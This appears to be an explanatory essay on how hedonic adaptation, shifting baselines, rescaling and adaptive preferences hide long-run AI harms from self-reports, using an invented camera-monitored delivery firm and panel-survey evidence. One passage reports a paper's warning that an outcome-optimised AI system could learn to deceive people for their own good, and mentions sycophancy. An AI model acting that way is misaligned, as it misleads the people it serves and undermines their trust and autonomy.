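# Hedonic adaptation and shifting baselines in measuring the long-run harms of AI

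## How a harm can grow while reports of it stay flat

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the good or bad feeling that a lasting change first produced. A person who loses a private office and gets an open-plan desk minds the change a lot in the first month and less in the second year, though the desk is the same. A related process affects the baseline, the past or expected state against which people and researchers judge the present. A shifting baseline moves as conditions change, within one lifetime or between generations, so past losses go unnoticed.

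Hedonic adaptation and shifting baselines make it hard to measure what AI does to people over years. The cheapest evidence to collect is self-report, which is any measure based on what people say about their own state, such as a satisfaction score. Complaint counts share its main weakness, because people complain only when they mind something and think complaining is worth the trouble.

A hypothetical delivery company fits its vans with cameras facing the driver. In the first year, the software flags phone use. In the second, the company adds a score for tiredness, and in the third, dispatchers start assigning routes by that score. Drivers file 200 complaints about the cameras in the first year, 120 in the second and 80 in the third.

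Real trucking firms have had a similar experience. In the autumn of 2022 the head of WorkHound, a driver-retention firm, said that drivers' immediate resistance to driver-facing cameras was "usually very high", according to FreightWaves' *Inward-facing cameras gain ground as drivers grumble*. In 2023 the American Transportation Research Institute reported that drivers who already worked under the cameras rated them 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10, a figure repeated in CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles*. Acceptance seems to have grown since then, though Truckinginfo's *4 Ways Fleets Can Address Truck Driver Privacy Concerns About Dash Cams* offers only anecdotal evidence.

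A manager at the invented company might conclude from the complaint count that the drivers have got over the cameras, and may be right, but the count would look the same if they had only stopped complaining. Rob Penner, chief executive of the carrier Bison Transport, told FreightWaves that all trucks would eventually need some version of these cameras. A driver who believes that has little reason to file a complaint in year three, however she feels about them.

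A return to normal behaviour doesn't show that a harm has ended. In Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, the psychologist Cornelius König says of monitored workers that "they become habituated", but he is talking about their performance, not their feelings. They work a little harder for a while and then go back to their routines. The same article cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid, covering more than 23,000 subjects, in which monitoring of any type tended to raise stress.

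### Five ways a report can go flat

The simplest possibility is that the drivers' feelings have adapted. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, describe several ways this can happen. Attention moves elsewhere, the response dulls, or interests change, as when someone who has lost the use of her legs takes up Scrabble instead of tennis. If the drivers have adapted, their distress has really shrunk, but other harms may remain, since the cameras still record and the dispatcher still has the score. Frederick and Loewenstein also raise a doubtful case, in which a person moves to a hot climate and reports getting used to the heat, but has bought an air conditioner and goes out less at midday. Similarly, a driver might no longer mind the camera because she has stopped ringing her children at lunch, which is itself a loss.

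Reports can also stay flat because people's baseline has moved. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. At first he is miserable and hardly cares whether the cell is seven feet or nine. Once seven feet has become his neutral point, he feels better and would go to some trouble to get the nine-foot cell. An investigator can therefore look at how people respond to the next change. People whose baseline has moved still react to it, while people whose responses have dulled altogether, which the chapter calls desensitisation, react much less.

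A baseline can also shift without anyone getting used to the harm. Drivers who join in the third year have never driven an unmonitored van for this company, so if turnover is high, their arrival alone may reduce complaints. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly made the generational version of this shift famous by describing colleagues who treated the fish stocks of their early careers as the natural state. In all these cases, the loss is just as large when measured from the original state.

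Rescaling is a change in what a survey score means to the person giving it, without a matching change in feeling. A driver who rated her working life 7 before the cameras may rate it 7 again in year three because she now uses 7 to mean "about as good as this job gets". She feels worse than she did, so she has been harmed even if only feelings count. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) formally distinguishes rescaling, which changes the link between feeling and score over time, from adaptation, which changes the link between circumstances and feeling. Both can produce the same series of scores. Ukrainians reported the same average life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, and Prati and Senik attribute this to rescaling.

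Resigned people still mind a condition but no longer object to it, because objecting seems useless. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow apply this idea to people who want to control what companies know about them but feel they can't. Draper and Turow regard giving up as a rational response. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, extend the idea to AI, after workshops with German pupils aged 15 to 18. The pupils set limits on their screen time, switched them off, and mostly blamed themselves. Resigned people know they are still suffering the harm, so an anonymous survey may detect it even when they don't complain.

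Adaptive preferences are harder to judge. A person forms one by scaling her desires back to what is probable or at least possible, as Breakey describes it in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. The classic example, in Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), is La Fontaine's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If we count only satisfied wants, the fox has lost nothing. Elster replies that the fox thinks the grapes are sour because he is convinced he will never have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. A driver who now says she never cared much about privacy at work would show no harm in a satisfaction survey. Whether she was harmed depends on what harm is, and philosophers disagree about that.

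Writers do not always distinguish between these. Frederick and Loewenstein cite an older term, "resigned adaptation", that covers both passive acceptance and lowered aspirations. But a driver who is only resigned to being watched would go back to an unwatched van if offered one, while a driver whose aspirations have fallen might not care about the offer. Normalisation is an even looser term. It means that a society comes to see a condition as unremarkable, whether or not it still hurts people. Any mixture of the five can cause it.

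All this assumes that people noticed the change to begin with. If they didn't, complaints never rise at all. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) warns that long-term use of AI systems may undermine users' emotional autonomy and shift their opinions without their awareness. According to California research discussed in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), employers often use AI to monitor employees without their knowledge or consent.

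To find out which of these explanations fits, the delivery company needs an outside measure, one that does not depend on how people feel about or grade their situation, such as a test result or an audit. Here, a log of how much footage managers watch would do. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that adaptation is well defined only when the response fades or holds steady while the condition itself stays constant or gets stronger, so the condition has to be recorded separately from the response. The company could also keep one depot without cameras as a holdout group, meaning people who go without a technology, or stay on an earlier version, so that researchers can compare others with them. It could run a withdrawal test, which means taking a technology away for a time to see what people can do, know or feel without it. Or it could measure what economists call willingness to accept, the smallest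 payment for which a person would give something up, by asking drivers at the camera-free depot for the smallest bonus that would persuade them to give up driving unwatched.

### A baseline that lags

Some simple arithmetic shows how far reports can drift from the loss behind them. Let C stand for conditions, on a scale where higher is better, and b for the baseline. Each year the baseline moves part of the way towards last year's conditions:

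b(t) = (1 − a) b(t−1) + a C(t−1)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. At a = 1 people compare this year only with last year, and at a = 0 they keep their original baseline permanently. Frederick and Loewenstein give this rule as a widely used model of adaptation, and illustrate it with a = 0.5 and examples such as a salesman's daily encyclopedia sales. After a long run of three sales a day, selling five on Tuesday feels like a gain of 2. He sells twelve on Wednesday, and by Friday his baseline is 6, so selling five feels like a loss of 1.

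Now let conditions fall by a fixed amount d every year, and suppose that dissatisfaction depends on the felt gap, b − C. Putting C(t) = C(t−1) − d into the rule gives

gap(t) = (1 − a) gap(t−1) + d

Each year the gap loses a fraction a of itself and gains d. It stops growing when the loss equals the gain, which happens when the gap is d/a. The numbers below use d = 0.2, a = 0.5 and a starting level of 10, and the decline stops after year 20.

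| Year | Conditions | Baseline | Felt gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 9.75 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.40 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 6.40 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 21 | 6.0 | 6.20 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 6.0 | 6.01 | 0.01 | 4.0 |

Between year 10 and year 20, the loss doubles but the felt gap stays the same. The baseline trails conditions by 1/a years, so people in year 20 are in effect comparing their lives with year 18. When the decline stops, the gap halves every year and soon becomes too small for any survey to detect, even though none of the loss has been recovered.

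Reports of this kind track the speed of a loss rather than its size. If the decline slows from 0.2 to 0.1 a year, the gap shrinks from 0.4 towards 0.2, and an analyst with only the survey would report an improvement even though things were still getting worse. The same arithmetic fits the delivery company. Suppose the first cameras cause the drivers a loss of 1 point and each later addition causes a loss of 0.1. The felt gap is 1 in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 0.4 in the third, in the same proportion as the 200, 120 and 80 complaints. By the third year, complaints have fallen by 60 per cent while the total loss has grown by a fifth.

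In principle, an analyst could calculate the total loss at any date by adding the present gap to a times the sum of all earlier gaps. This requires a full record from before the decline began and a good estimate of a. But a is hard to estimate, because a gap that has settled at 0.4 is equally consistent with a twenty-year loss of 2 points if a = 0.25, 4 points if a = 0.5, or 8 points if a = 1.

The model can also understate how much harm people's reports miss. Forecasters call the same rule simple exponential smoothing. *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) explains that averages of past values stay biased when the data follow a steady trend, unless the forecaster adds a term for the trend. People may add such a term too. Drivers who have learned to expect another feature every January subtract the expected decline from their baseline in advance, so the gap shrinks to zero while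 the decline continues at the same rate.

Other complications have the opposite effect. Some experiences are bad whatever people are used to, and Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant to the formula for these, so that dissatisfaction need not fade to zero. They also report a proposal that people adapt more slowly to deteriorations than to improvements. With a = 0.1 for losses, the gap in the example would approach 2 instead of 0.4. Some baselines hardly move. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 apparently felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing their circumstances with their former wealth. Judging how well the model fits a given harm therefore requires evidence about that harm.

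### When complaints rise and conditions improve

Self-reports can also err in the other direction. Frederick and Loewenstein cite the "revolution of rising expectations", the observation that revolutions tend to come just after conditions begin to improve. Early gains lead people to expect more, and they grow frustrated when further gains come too slowly or not at all.

For people to feel dissatisfied while conditions steadily improve, their baseline has to run ahead of those conditions, based on what they expect in the future. The lagging rule cannot produce this by itself, because a lagging baseline stays below rising conditions and leaves people mildly pleased. Suppose people come to expect an improvement of 0.3 points a year and get 0.2. After ten years they are 2 points better off but feel 1 point short. For this reason, a delivery company that lets drivers review their own footage may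 receive more complaints than one that doesn't.

First-year complaints can also overstate a harm, if drivers feared dismissals that never came. The later fall in complaints would then be a correction. Asking about a harm can also add distress. Frederick and Loewenstein recount that researchers who interviewed people bereaved by car crashes worried that their questions had raised the distress scores. A rising series is therefore no better a guide than a flat one until someone has checked the conditions themselves.

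### Surveillance, degraded information and lost autonomy

These errors can affect measurements of three long-run harms from AI, to different degrees. Surveillance is the most visible of the three. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that thousands of employers track where workers are, what they produce and what they write, and that AI lets them assemble the results into "dossiers" and try to predict behaviour. People object at first. *More complaints, worse performance when AI monitors employees* (Dean, 2024) summarises Cornell research in which monitoring by AI made people feel a greater loss of autonomy than oversight by humans did. Because employers often bring in such systems in a single step, the lagging model would predict an early burst of complaints followed by a long decline, even if the harm never eased.

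Information can degrade as AI systems write or select more of what people read, becoming less accurate, less varied or harder to check. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes how the design of digital systems increasingly steers people's attention, which determines the information they process. People who believe a false claim don't notice that they have been misinformed, so complaints measure this harm poorly even before people get used to it.

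Lost autonomy means that people become less able to decide and do things for themselves, or less used to doing so. AI now supports decisions in professional, skilled and personal life (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, *Autonomy by Design*, 2025), and people usually welcome the help at the time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) contrasts that immediate value with possible long-term costs to cognitive capacity and agency. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that single-session tests miss reduced self-efficacy and gradual over-reliance, because these build up through many small nudges. The felt gap is least informative in cases like this, where d is small and the period is long. People do sometimes notice the change. One of the German pupils told Siebold and colleagues, "I think we're all just getting dumber," but the researchers found that pupils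 kept using ChatGPT for schoolwork because abstaining meant falling behind.

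## Decide what counts as harm when people no longer mind it

Suppose the delivery company interviews its drivers in the fifth year and finds one who minded the cameras at first but is now content. Her feelings have actually recovered, and she hasn't just resigned herself to the cameras or changed how she rates her feelings. The cameras still film every minute of her shift. The company can't decide whether to record a harm by doing more interviews, because the answer depends on what "harm" means. If harm is felt distress, hers ended when she finished adapting. If it is something else, asking about her feelings is the wrong way to measure it.

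Before collecting any data, researchers need to decide whether a loss still counts as harm once people stop minding it. If they wait until they have seen the results, they will be tempted to choose the definition that suits them. For example, a company with falling complaints will tend to define harm as distress, while a union looking at the same figures will tend to define it as lost liberty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) defines harm as anything that makes a person's life go worse for her, even if it only deprives her of a benefit. The entry mostly uses a comparative version, in which she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. This version still doesn't specify what "worse" means.

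### Four standards of harm

On the experience standard, a life goes worse when it feels worse. Say the driver rated her working day 7 before the cameras, 5 in the first year and 7 again in the fifth. A comparison of the first and last ratings shows no loss. But without the cameras she might have reached 8 by the fifth year, in which case they are still lowering her rating by a point. To find out, the company would need to compare her ratings with those of drivers at a depot without cameras.

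On the informed-preference standard, people are worse off when they get something they would not choose if they knew both options well. In *The Standard of Living*, a lecture first given in 1985, Sen (2024) shows that satisfying people's preferences may not make them happier. He describes a person who keeps ranking two bundles of goods the same way but comes to enjoy everything less. She can end up with the bundle she has always preferred and still be less happy than before. The driver is in the opposite position. She has become easier to please, so a watched van now satisfies her as much as an unwatched one once did, but she would still take the unwatched van if anyone offered it.

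The capability standard, which Sen favours, looks at what a person is able to do and be. He calls the living conditions people may achieve, such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame, "functionings", and the ability to achieve them "capabilities". Possessions are a poor measure of either, since a man with a parasitic disease may eat more than his poorer neighbour and still be more undernourished. Under this standard, the company would ask whether the driver can phone her children at lunch, rest without lowering her score, or argue with a dispatcher about a route. If the cameras have taken those things away, they have harmed her, however she feels. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, insists that the political goal is capability, not actual functioning, so a driver who could switch the camera off at lunch but never does has lost nothing.

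The rights standard concerns what other people may do to the driver. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) imagine a Mr A who would rather not read a certain book, but wants even more strongly for Ms B not to read it. If only the strength of a desire counts, his wish about her reading matters more than his wish about his own. They reply that he may have a right to decide what he reads, but not what she reads. Likewise, a manager's strong wish to watch a driver need not outweigh her faint wish to be left alone. If the company has no valid ground for filming her, it wrongs her whether or not she notices, and her contentment matters only if it amounts to real consent. This wrong need not make her life go worse, but anyone auditing an AI system will usually have to count it too.

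### Sour grapes and contented poverty

The case against trusting contentment starts with Elster's fox, but his essay for Sen and Williams's collection also works through a larger example, the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that people before it were satisfied because they wanted little. Industry makes them richer but raises their wants even faster. They are now more frustrated than before, yet they would refuse to go back, and would like a further stage in which more people share the gains. A utilitarian who only ranks preferences can recommend nothing, because people prefer the old life before the change and the new life after it. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to recommend the old life, which Elster finds unacceptable. He denies that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy, and says we don't want to solve social problems with "vast doses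 of tranquillisers".

This argument will persuade only readers who think autonomy matters apart from how it feels. A strict hedonist can accept the recommendation. But anyone who agrees with Elster about industry should reason the same way about AI, where the change may go in the opposite direction. If a system leaves people wanting less and feeling better, that doesn't settle whether they are better off.

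Elster also suggests ways to tell sour grapes from an honest change of mind. One is to reverse the change in circumstances and see whether the preference reverses too. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learnt something about city life or may just have got used to it. If he returns to the country and soon prefers that again, habit is the likelier explanation. The company could test the driver's preference in the same way by moving her to the camera-free depot for six months and then back. Elster admits that irreversible preferences can also come from addiction, so a preference that survives the move is not always a sound one. Another test is whether the person was free to choose otherwise. If the driver knows she can have an unwatched van on the same terms and still takes the watched one, necessity didn't shape her preference, though some other suspect influence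 might have.

Elster's most formal test, which he offers tentatively, compares a person's rankings before and after her options change. She may become indifferent between two things she used to rank, but she should not reverse their order. In symbols, no pair x and y should satisfy both x P₁ y and y P₂ x, where P₁ and P₂ stand for strict preference under the old and new sets of options. Elster's example of a reversal is a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, would rather be a guard than free. A driver who once preferred no camera and is now indifferent passes the test. If she now prefers the camera, she fails it, but the company should ask why before discounting her view, since she may have learnt that the footage clears her after a crash.

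Sen describes someone poor, exploited, overworked and ill, whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen accepts that this man's happiness has some value, but not that it shows he is living well. Desires are no better a guide to how well people live, because those whom society has defeated may lack the courage to want what others confidently want. Begon, in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), repeats Sen's best-known example, in which widows in Bengal reported better health than widowers although the widows' health was worse.

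A driver's report of being content is still weak evidence that the cameras are harmless. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers would say they were content if the cameras were harmless, and 60 per cent would say so if the cameras had harmed them and they had adapted. One contented answer then moves even odds to 4 to 3 in favour of the cameras being harmless.

Elster worries about preferences that form without a person noticing, but Nussbaum thinks an adapted preference is bad when its object is something a person should not prefer. Begon reports that Nussbaum sees nothing wrong with an adult who has drifted away from a childhood dream of becoming the world's best opera singer. Nussbaum discusses videos that an Indian women's organisation made to show women their options, and argues that nobody would call the videos progress if they taught women to hide in the house all day. So a researcher needs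 a view about which goods matter, and can't get one by studying how preferences form.

### The charge of paternalism

A researcher who overrules a contented person's judgment claims to know that person's interests better than they do. The history of disability shows that such claims can do serious harm. People long assumed that disabled lives were very bad, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the denial of life-saving treatment to disabled infants among the results. Disabled people rate their own wellbeing somewhat below the population average, but not nearly as low as many non-disabled people assume. If a sceptic dismisses these ratings as mere adaptation, nothing disabled people say could change the sceptic's mind, and the sceptic still needs independent evidence that their lives go badly.

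The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, whose objection Begon discusses, argues that the capability approach repeats the mistake. If the list of central capabilities includes bodily health and the use of the senses, a deaf woman who values her life seems to prefer the wrong thing, and her own view does not count. The reasoning may also be circular, because people with reliable preferences draw up the list, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that blanket claims that disabled people misjudge their own quality of life are unjustified under both common accounts of adaptive preference, one based on autonomy and the other on wellbeing. Researchers should take the same care with monitored workers and chatbot users. They may discount a particular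 report for a stated reason, but not a whole group's reports because of the conditions its members live under.

Begon responds by separating a person's interests from what others owe her. A widow who gives her food to her children may understand her choice, and may even be acting in her own interest, but her acceptance of hunger is no reason to spend less on widows' health. A researcher can therefore disregard that acceptance when deciding what she is entitled to, without calling her irrational. Begon would do this only when people lacked the opportunity they say they don't need. By that rule, a driver who has never worked unmonitored can't tell us much about the value of privacy at work, but one who chose a monitored van when an unmonitored one was available can.

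This proposal has a weakness for measuring harm over decades, because Begon lets the list of central capabilities change with what people can reasonably expect. The same poor health may be a deprivation in the twentieth century but not in the sixteenth. The list grows when expectations rise, but it could also shrink if people come to expect less privacy, and the capability standard would then have a shifting baseline of its own. Researchers who use the standard should write out their list and date it.

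Khader accepts that some preferences need changing but objects to treating the people who hold them as defective. In *Adaptive Preferences*, she argues that describing such preferences as failures of autonomy encourages outsiders to discount what deprived people say. Her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* instead defines them as preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that they might give up after scrutiny and in better conditions. Researchers can test the last part by improving the conditions and seeing whether people give up the preferences.

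Khader also lists mistakes that outsiders make, and a researcher could make each of them about the van drivers. A driver may be making the best of bad options, so her choice is weak evidence of what she would choose from better ones. She may accept the camera because this depot is near her son's school, trading one good for another. Or she may live well in a way the researcher finds unfamiliar. Khader's remedy is to work out with the people concerned what flourishing would involve for them. The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what these preferences are from premises about how it is decent to treat people. The objection seems logically right, but a researcher can adopt Khader's checks without accepting her theory.

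Other philosophers go further and defend many adaptive preferences as fully rational. On one such view, a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. A runner who takes up swimming after a knee injury, and on reflection is glad she did, passes this test. But it is hard to say how much reflection is enough. People can calmly endorse foolish preferences, and nobody can reflect with full information about every alternative. The test also assumes that whatever changed the preference did not impair the person's ability to reflect.

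### Losing the way and losing one's judgement

A woman who has followed GPS directions for ten years might be unable to cross her own city without them. She feels no worse and probably gets lost less often. She remembers paper maps and could switch the phone off any day, but she doesn't want to go back. Judged by how she feels and what she wants, she hasn't been harmed. As for capability, Begon argues that a person with a mobility impairment may lack a central capability without a wheelchair but has it once someone provides one, as long as buildings are accessible. By the same reasoning, the woman can find her way as long as she has a working phone.

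The remaining risk is that the phone fails. If that happens on one trip in 500 and delays her 40 minutes each time, the average delay is about five seconds a trip, and the phone could easily save her more time than that. An average can hide a rare disaster, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about disabilities, so an ambulance crew should weigh the risk differently. If the navigation company sells her location history, that may violate her rights, but it is a separate harm from the lost skill.

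A man might ask a chatbot about every moral choice he faces, such as whether to report a colleague or how much he owes an ageing parent. After some years, he might no longer form his own view first. He would feel better, because these choices used to keep him awake. Asking whether he would endorse this on reflection helps less than it did with GPS, because the moral judgment he would use to reflect may have weakened, and he might well ask the chatbot.

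The comparison with a wheelchair also fails, because a wheelchair only helps its user carry out her decisions, whereas the chatbot influences what he decides. On Nussbaum's account, practical reason is a capability that shapes the exercise of all the others, so losing it would affect them too, in a way that a poor sense of direction does not. Still, he has lost the habit of making moral judgements on his own, and he may not have lost the ability. People have always taken moral advice from priests and friends, and a good adviser can improve a person's judgement. If he can still reach a view unaided, give reasons for it and reject bad advice, he has kept the capability and chosen not to use it. A withdrawal test could show whether he can. If he can't, he has been seriously harmed, even though he may never feel it.

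### Where recent AI papers stand

*Affective AI Safety* defines affective harm as an effect on someone's emotional life that sets back her wellbeing, undermines her emotional autonomy, or impairs her ability to regulate her emotions or act as herself, "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". The paper compares how people stop minding such effects to adaptive preference formation, but holds that AI systems can reshape feelings directly. Because feelings guide attention, a person may stop noticing the things she no longer cares about. This is a problem for anyone who relies on reflective endorsement. But if the paper's approach treats complaints as evidence of harm and contentment as evidence of harm the person can't see, no answer could count against it. The part of the definition about regulating emotions is the easiest to defend against this objection, because researchers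 can test whether a user can calm herself without the system.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare, because an AI system may satisfy wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Heavy engagement could then show only that the system is good at meeting a demand it created. Ruan would instead value a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it.

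Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want developers to judge AI advice by results they name in advance, such as clinical outcomes, rather than by rater satisfaction. They concede that someone must choose which results count, since advice about education could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they normally let the user's goal decide. That works less well if the system has shaped the goal, which is Ruan's worry. Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system optimised purely for outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. They call this paternalism the mirror image of sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear, and they rule out both by making honesty a fixed constraint.

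These are conceptual arguments. They give reasons to look past contentment, but they don't show how many contented users have been harmed.

### Name the standard and the finding that would clear it

Before collecting data, a researcher should write down the study's standard of harm and what result would count as finding no harm. For the delivery company, the entries might look like this.

| Standard | What to measure | Result that would count as no harm |
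|---|---|---|
| Experience | Mood and distress during shifts, at watched and camera-free depots | Watched drivers feel no worse |
| Informed preference | Choice of van, at equal pay, after six months in each | Drivers who know both don't favour the unwatched van |
| Capabilities | What drivers can do, against a list dated before the cameras | They can still do everything on the list |
| Rights | Notice, consent and actual use of footage, from an audit | The company has kept to lawful terms that drivers freely accepted |

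Researchers have to be able to describe a result that would count as no harm. Otherwise, the study can only confirm what they already believed. They should define "no worse" as no worse by more than a stated amount, and the study should be large enough to detect a difference of that size.

A study may use several standards, and sometimes they can be combined without weights. Sen points out that a life with more of one valuable thing and no less of any other ranks higher, whatever their relative importance. So if the cameras take away some of the drivers' capabilities and bring no gain on any other standard, the company can report a harm without further argument. If drivers feel safer but can do less, there is no overall ranking until someone defends a set of weights, and the report should give both results.

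For slow losses such as weakened judgement, the capability standard is the best place to start, because researchers can check it without asking people how they feel. They should still consider distress alongside it. Suppose the contented driver has worked in vans with and without cameras, can do everything on the dated list, knows what happens to the footage and still picks the van with the camera at the same pay. If she also feels no worse than drivers at the camera-free depot, the company should record no harm to her.

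## Find out which losses people get used to

If the delivery company adopts the experience standard, it needs to know how long distress usually lasts after a loss like this one. Many believe that people get used to almost anything, and they usually cite *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, a 1978 study by the psychologists Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman.

They interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people whom accidents had left paralysed, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96. The accident victims were significantly less happy than the comparison group, and the winners were slightly happier, though with groups this small the winners' lead could easily be chance. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) points out that the study does not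 show that winners are no happier than anyone else or that paralysed people are just as happy, although many writers have cited it as proof of both.

The study also couldn't show change, because nobody had asked these people beforehand how happy they were. Clark, Diener and colleagues suggest in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that people with spinal injuries may have been happier than average before their accidents, since outgoing people are more likely to do the things that cause such injuries. If so, a comparison with the general population would understate how much their happiness fell.

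### Following the same people for years

Later researchers turned to panel surveys, which question the same people every year. Clark and colleagues used twenty years of a German panel, from 1984 to 2003, in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. For unemployment, their model is roughly

satisfaction = a + controls + θ₀U₀ + θ₁U₁ + … + θ₅U₅ + error

Here a is a person's own usual level, so the model compares each person with themselves at other times, not with other people. U₀ equals 1 in the person's first year out of work and 0 otherwise, U₁ does the same for the second year, and U₅ covers five years or more. Each θ is the effect of being unemployed for that long. If people never adapt, all the θs are about equally negative, and if they adapt completely, the later ones are close to zero.

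The table gives these effects for unemployed men and widowed women, along with results for poverty from a later study of the same panel.

| Time since it began | Unemployment (men) | Widowhood (women) | Poverty (both sexes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | −0.76 | −1.02 | −0.23 |
| 1–2 years | −0.78 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| 2–3 years | −0.59 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| 3–4 years | −0.67 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| 4–5 years | −0.85 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
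| 5 years or more | −0.52 | 0.32 | −0.21 |

Widows start lower than unemployed men but are back at their usual level by the third year. Men who stay unemployed recover little, if at all. The last figure for these men is uncertain because it comes from only 70 yearly interviews, compared with more than a thousand for the first year. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.90 to −0.14, which is compatible with no adaptation or with a recovery of four-fifths. The evidence against adaptation comes mainly from the earlier years.

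Studies disagree on whether people fully adapt to widowhood. *Life Satisfaction Set Point*, by Fujita and Diener, cites a 2003 paper by Lucas, Clark, Georgellis and Diener which concluded that people do not fully adapt even after several years. *Lags and Leads*, by the same four researchers, could not reject complete adaptation. Their papers agree that adaptation to unemployment is incomplete at best.

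A layoff has a much shorter effect on satisfaction than unemployment does. With income and current employment held constant, being laid off lowers a man's satisfaction by 0.25 points in the first year and 0.20 in the second, and has no measurable effect after that. Men's satisfaction is already down 0.16 points in the year before a layoff, so a survey taken after the company has announced its cameras would probably set the baseline too low.

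Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 Germans between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median. The effect of poverty on life satisfaction stayed between −0.2 and −0.3 however long the poverty lasted. Unemployment doesn't explain this, since fewer than a tenth of the falls into poverty came with the loss of a job. Differences in who stays poor don't seem to explain it either, because the pattern is equally flat among people with long spells of poverty. An earlier version, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2013), found that people who had once been poor were still less satisfied after they had escaped. A harm can therefore outlast its cause, and an investigator who stops measuring when the cause ends will miss that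 part of it.

### Disability, where the method changes the answer

Oswald and Powdthavee studied disability in a British panel that uses a 7-point scale. Among 61 people with at least five consecutive years of answers, average satisfaction was 4.8 before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened and 4.1 two years later. To estimate adaptation in the wider sample, they used

satisfaction = α₀ + α₁D + α₂P + α₃(D × P) + controls

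D is 1 if a person is disabled this year, and P is the share of the previous three years that she spent disabled. The effect is α₁ at onset and α₁ + α₂ + α₃ for someone disabled throughout. When the model compares people only with themselves, the loss from moderate disability is 0.41 points at onset and 0.20 after three years, so about half of it has gone. The loss from severe disability falls from 0.60 to 0.41 points, a recovery of about a third.

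These percentages depend heavily on the method. When the model also uses differences between people, the estimated adaptation disappears. When it includes only people who stayed in the survey throughout, the estimate rises to more than 60 per cent for severe disability and may be complete for moderate disability. The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same data sets with methods closer to the one that uses differences between people, and concluded in 2007 that there was essentially no adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee could not fully explain the disagreement. Their approach seems better suited to the question, because people who have been disabled for a long time may differ from others in ways unrelated to adaptation. But part of the recovery may be physical, and some of it may be rescaling.

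In a newer British panel covering 2009 to 2018, Poole (2022) found that severity was the largest driver of changes in wellbeing after disability began. An average for "disability" would therefore mislead anyone predicting how a particular person will fare, and an average for "surveillance" probably would too.

### No fixed set point

Some psychologists have explained recovery with set-point theory, which holds that each person returns to a stable, largely inherited level of wellbeing after good or bad events. If that were strictly true, long-run harms could not appear in measures of life satisfaction.

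Fujita and Diener tested the idea of a fixed set point on 3,608 Germans who had answered the satisfaction question every year from 1984 to 2000. They compared each person's average over the first five years with their average over the last five. If everyone had a fixed set point, about 5 per cent should have shown a significant change by chance. Instead, 24 per cent did, with 18 per cent falling and 6 per cent rising. Those who changed moved by an average of 2.2 points. The two averages correlated at 0.51, so people's satisfaction was moderately stable, but much less stable than their weight.

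The 5 per cent benchmark may be too low because it assumes that each year is independent. A bad patch can last several years, and slow swings around a fixed point would produce extra "significant" changes. Still, almost 9 per cent of the sample moved by 3 points or more between five-year averages, which is hard to explain as a bad patch. Although the study doesn't show what caused these changes, it does show that researchers can't assume people will return to where they started.

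### Noise, where the body and the questionnaire disagree

Frederick and Loewenstein's chapter on adaptation describes a study by Neil Weinstein, who interviewed people living near a new highway four months after it opened and again a year later. They were no less annoyed the second time and had become more pessimistic about ever getting used to the noise.

*Environmental noise, sleep and health*, a 2007 review by the physiologist Alain Muzet, concluded that people may feel they have got used to night-time noise within days or weeks, while their cardiovascular responses stay the same over long periods. A researcher who relied on a morning questionnaire would record full adaptation even though a heart monitor would show none, so the questionnaire can't be used to show that the body has adapted. Finding out whether those heart responses do lasting damage would require evidence about disease.

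### What seems to predict adaptation

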